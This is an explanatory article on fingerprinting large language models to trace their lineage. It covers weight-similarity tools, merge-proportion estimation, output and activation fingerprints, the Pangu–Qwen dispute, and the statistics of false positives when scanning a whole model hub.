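The tool identified the right parent for all 13 models that counted towards the score, with probabilities of 0.94 or higher. None of the 107 pairs of unrelated models scored above 0.66. Adil and Aamir evaluated the other two models separately because they didn't expect an answer for them. One was SOLAR-10.7B, whose developers had extended a 32-layer model to 48 layers. modelDNA reported no match, even though SOLAR does have a parent. The other was a GPTQ copy, whose packed weights the tool can't read. The tool returned no verdict but ranked the right parent first.

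These results are promising, but the test was small, and Adil and Aamir built the tool, chose the models and ran the benchmark themselves. Even if the 107 pairs were independent, finding no errors among them would only rule out a false-positive rate above 2.8%, at 95% confidence. The pairs aren't fully independent, because many of them share models. Likewise, 13 correct answers out of 13 are compatible with a detection rate as low as 79%. The fingerprints are public, so other people can repeat the calculations and add models.

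Comparing weights cannot detect distillation into a model that started from random weights. Deliberate alteration has also defeated some fingerprints that researchers believed were robust.

### Finding the proportions of a merge

A merged model resembles each of its parents, and if the parents were fine-tuned from the same base, it resembles all of them almost perfectly. Adil and Aamir look at the differences between the parents to find how much each one contributed.

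Suppose parent A has the weights 0.100, −0.300 and 0.500, parent B has 0.104, −0.302 and 0.500, and the merged model has 0.1012, −0.3006 and 0.500. Each pair has a cosine similarity above 0.9999. Subtracting A's weights leaves (0.004, −0.002, 0) for B and (0.0012, −0.0006, 0) for the merged model. The merged model's differences are 0.3 times B's, so the merged model is 70% A and 30% B.

In general, the method finds the proportions that add up to 1 and minimize the squared error. It needs no extra downloads, because a merged model's sampled weights combine its parents' sampled weights in the same proportions. Some merging methods also drop or adjust individual weights, which adds noise to the result.

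Adil and Aamir tested this on merges with published recipes. The maker of NeuralPipe-7B-slerp had varied the proportions from layer to layer, and the estimates for the attention matrices followed the published curve with a correlation of 0.999. For Monarch-7B, which has three parents, the results were also close:

| Parent of Monarch-7B | Published proportion | Estimated proportion |
|---|---|---|
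| First | 0.36 | 0.371 |
| Second | 0.34 | 0.347 |
| Third | 0.30 | 0.291 |

Even so, the tool did not confirm that Monarch-7B was a merge. It requires the mixture to remove at least 30% of the error left by the best single parent, and this mixture removed 22%. A lower threshold would cause false positives, because adding an irrelevant second parent to an ordinary fine-tuned model can remove about 25% by chance.

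The user also has to supply the list of possible parents. AlphaMonarch-7B is a fine-tuned version of Monarch-7B, and the tool assigned Monarch-7B a proportion of 1.000 when it was on the list. When Monarch-7B was left out, the tool assigned 0.44 to a grandparent, which reflects shared ancestry rather than a proportion anyone used to make the model.

### Comparing likely next words

People who can use a model but can't download it have to rely on its outputs. *TokenPrint* (Wu, Zhao and Chen, 2026) gives each model the openings of 250 sentences, such as "The capital of France is", and collects the 20 most likely next tokens for each. It then compares two models by Jaccard similarity, which is the number of tokens on both lists divided by the number on at least one. If two lists of 20 share 18 tokens, the similarity is 18/22, or 0.82. The paper's main results use predictions from just before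 the model's last layers, which requires access to its internals, but the final outputs separated model families slightly better.

Wu and colleagues compared 32 models, then tested quantized versions of two of them:

| Pair | Similarity |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B and its 8-bit copy | 0.92 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B and its 4-bit copy | 0.85 |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct and its 4-bit copy | 0.82 |
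| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-32B | 0.81 |
| Models with no documented relationship, on average | 0.22 |

Qwen made the Instruct model from the base model Qwen2.5-32B. The Instruct model is only 0.01 closer to its own 4-bit copy than to that base model, a difference of about a tenth of a token per list of 20. Both scores correctly indicate a relationship, but they barely distinguish a copy of the Instruct model from its parent.

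Similar outputs don't prove descent either, because they can come from common training data. The Pythia models, a research series in several sizes, were trained on the same text but share no weights. Their average similarity score with one another was 0.48, compared with 0.39 between distilled models and their bases. Each average covers only three pairs, and correcting for shared vocabulary lowers the scores to 0.35 and 0.33. But other organisations' models that were trained on the same text as Pythia also scored well above unrelated ones.

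The method is better at narrowing a search. For five R1 distillations, Wu and colleagues ranked 33 possible relatives. The true base ranked first once and second four times, each time behind a close relative of the base, such as its Instruct version.

### Comparing internal activity

Someone who has the weights can also run the model and record the numbers that each layer passes to the next. Xu and Sheng (2026), in *A Behavioral Fingerprint for Large Language Models*, record these numbers for prompts that a model should refuse and for harmless ones. They average the numbers for each kind of prompt, subtract one average from the other, and combine the resulting directions from the middle layers into a "refusal vector". They use this vector as the model's fingerprint and compare two fingerprints by cosine similarity.

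| Relationship to the original model | Similarity of refusal vectors |
|---|---|
| Quantized | 0.97–0.99 |
| Fine-tuned | 0.68–0.93 |
| Merged | 0.67–0.79 |
| Independently trained | near 0 |

In a larger test, the method assigned all 76 derived models to the right family. All of them came from the six candidate families, so the test couldn't measure how often the method would wrongly assign a model from outside those families. Based on eight independently trained models, Xu and Sheng suggest rejecting matches that score below 0.2. Heavy changes to a model lower its score. A pruned descendant of Llama 3.1 8B scored only about 0.3 when compared with other descendants of the same model.

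Tang and colleagues record how a model's internal numbers change from layer to layer. Suppose one layer turns the list (3, 4) into (6, 4), and the next turns that into (6, 8). The first change has length 3, which is 0.6 times the length of (3, 4), and the second has length 4, which is about 0.55 times the length of (6, 4). The list ends at a distance of 5 from where it started. For each of 200 short texts, the fingerprint consists of the relative size of each change, the difference between that and the relative size at the layer before, and the distance from the start so far. Reordering the numbers in the lists doesn't affect any of these lengths, so the fingerprint also works on the reordered copy.

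The TrFP paper compared its method with five others on 56 models from seven families. A pair of models counted as related if it scored at least 0.5.

| Method | What it compares | Average, related pairs | Average, unrelated pairs | Related pairs accepted | Unrelated pairs rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PCS | all weights, by cosine | 0.906 | 0.034 | 91.7% | 100% |
| ICS | products of weight matrices | 0.933 | 0.003 | 93.9% | 100% |
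| REEF | internal numbers at one layer | 0.889 | 0.728 | 100% | 0% |
| CREF | responses to chosen concepts | 0.898 | 0.692 | 100% | 2.1% |
| AttnDiff | changes in attention | 0.988 | 0.751 | 100% | 28.6% |
| TrFP | changes from layer to layer | 0.887 | 0.248 | 100% | 100% |

REEF accepted every unrelated pair, partly because a statistical error in its similarity measure produces high scores when there are few texts and the lists of numbers are long. With 200 texts and lists of 8,192 numbers, two sets of random numbers scored 0.976. A corrected formula reduced the score to 0.001.

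Even after the correction, seven unrelated models had an average similarity of 0.69, compared with 0.46 for the same architectures with random weights. Training on similar text apparently makes the internal activity of different models more alike, as it does their outputs. A higher threshold wouldn't cleanly separate related models from unrelated ones, because one Qwen3 model was more similar to an unrelated model (0.685) than to its own Instruct version (0.674).

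TrFP made no errors in this comparison, but its designers chose the models and ran the test.

### The dispute over Pangu

How strongly a similarity score indicates common origin depends on what unrelated models score on the same measure. A cosine similarity of 0.7 between two models' weights is strong evidence of common origin, but a REEF similarity of 0.7 is almost no evidence.

This became a public issue in July 2025, when an anonymous group called HonestAGI claimed that Huawei had derived its Pangu Pro MoE model from Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B. The group had measured the spread (standard deviation) of the weights in each layer's attention matrices, which gives one curve per model from the first layer to the last. The correlation between the curves for Pangu and Qwen was 0.927. Huawei denied deriving its model from Qwen.

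Two such curves can have a high correlation even if the models share no weights. Suppose the spread in four successive layers is 0.020, 0.022, 0.025 and 0.027 in one model, and 0.014, 0.018, 0.019 and 0.023 in another. The correlation is 0.96 because both curves rise. Real curves have a few dozen points, but they may still have similar shapes if developers use similar architectures and training methods.

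Adil and Aamir write that people argued about the figure of 0.927 for days, until somebody showed it next to the correlations for unrelated models, which were roughly 0.3 to 0.7. The figure is unusual by comparison, but how unusual depends on how many unrelated pairs were measured and how they were chosen. If 20 unrelated pairs had all scored lower, another unrelated pair of the same kind would still have a 1 in 21 chance of scoring highest. Models with similar designs and training data would be a fairer comparison than a random selection.

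Even a very unusual score wouldn't show who copied whom, since the correlation is the same in both directions and two models can resemble each other because both descend from a third. The group's analysis later disappeared from the internet, and no neutral party repeated it, so the dispute remained unresolved. modelDNA now prints the scores of unrelated models next to each result, and anyone can repeat its calculations.

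### Searching a whole hub

Even a rare error matters when a host checks millions of models. Suppose 2,000 of the 2.9 million repositories on Hugging Face contain descendants of a model the host wants to remove, and a test finds all 2,000. The next table shows how many unrelated repositories the test would also report.

| False-positive rate | Unrelated repositories reported | Share of reports that are correct |
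|---|---|---|
| 2.8% | about 81,000 | 2.4% |
| 1% | about 29,000 | 6.5% |
| 0.1% | about 2,900 | 41% |
| 0.01% | about 290 | 87% |

The 2.8% in the top row is the highest error rate compatible with modelDNA's benchmark. The true rate may be far lower, but 107 pairs are too few to show that. Demonstrating a rate below 0.01% with 95% confidence would require testing about 30,000 independent unrelated pairs with no errors.

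The host can improve these odds by first reading only the headers and setting aside models whose tensors have different shapes. If 50,000 repositories remained, including all 2,000 descendants, a test with a false-positive rate of 1% would flag 480 unrelated ones, and 81% of the repositories it flagged would be descendants. The false-positive rate could be higher in this group, however, because unrelated models of the same shape may be harder to tell apart than the average pair. The filter would also discard descendants pruned to a different shape.

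Reading headers first also saves time. At two minutes per model, fingerprinting all 2.9 million repositories one after another would take 11 years.

A positive result from the same test is far more convincing when there is already reason to suspect a particular model. If other evidence puts the probability that the model descends from the release at 50%, a positive result raises it to 97%, even with a false-positive rate of 2.8%.
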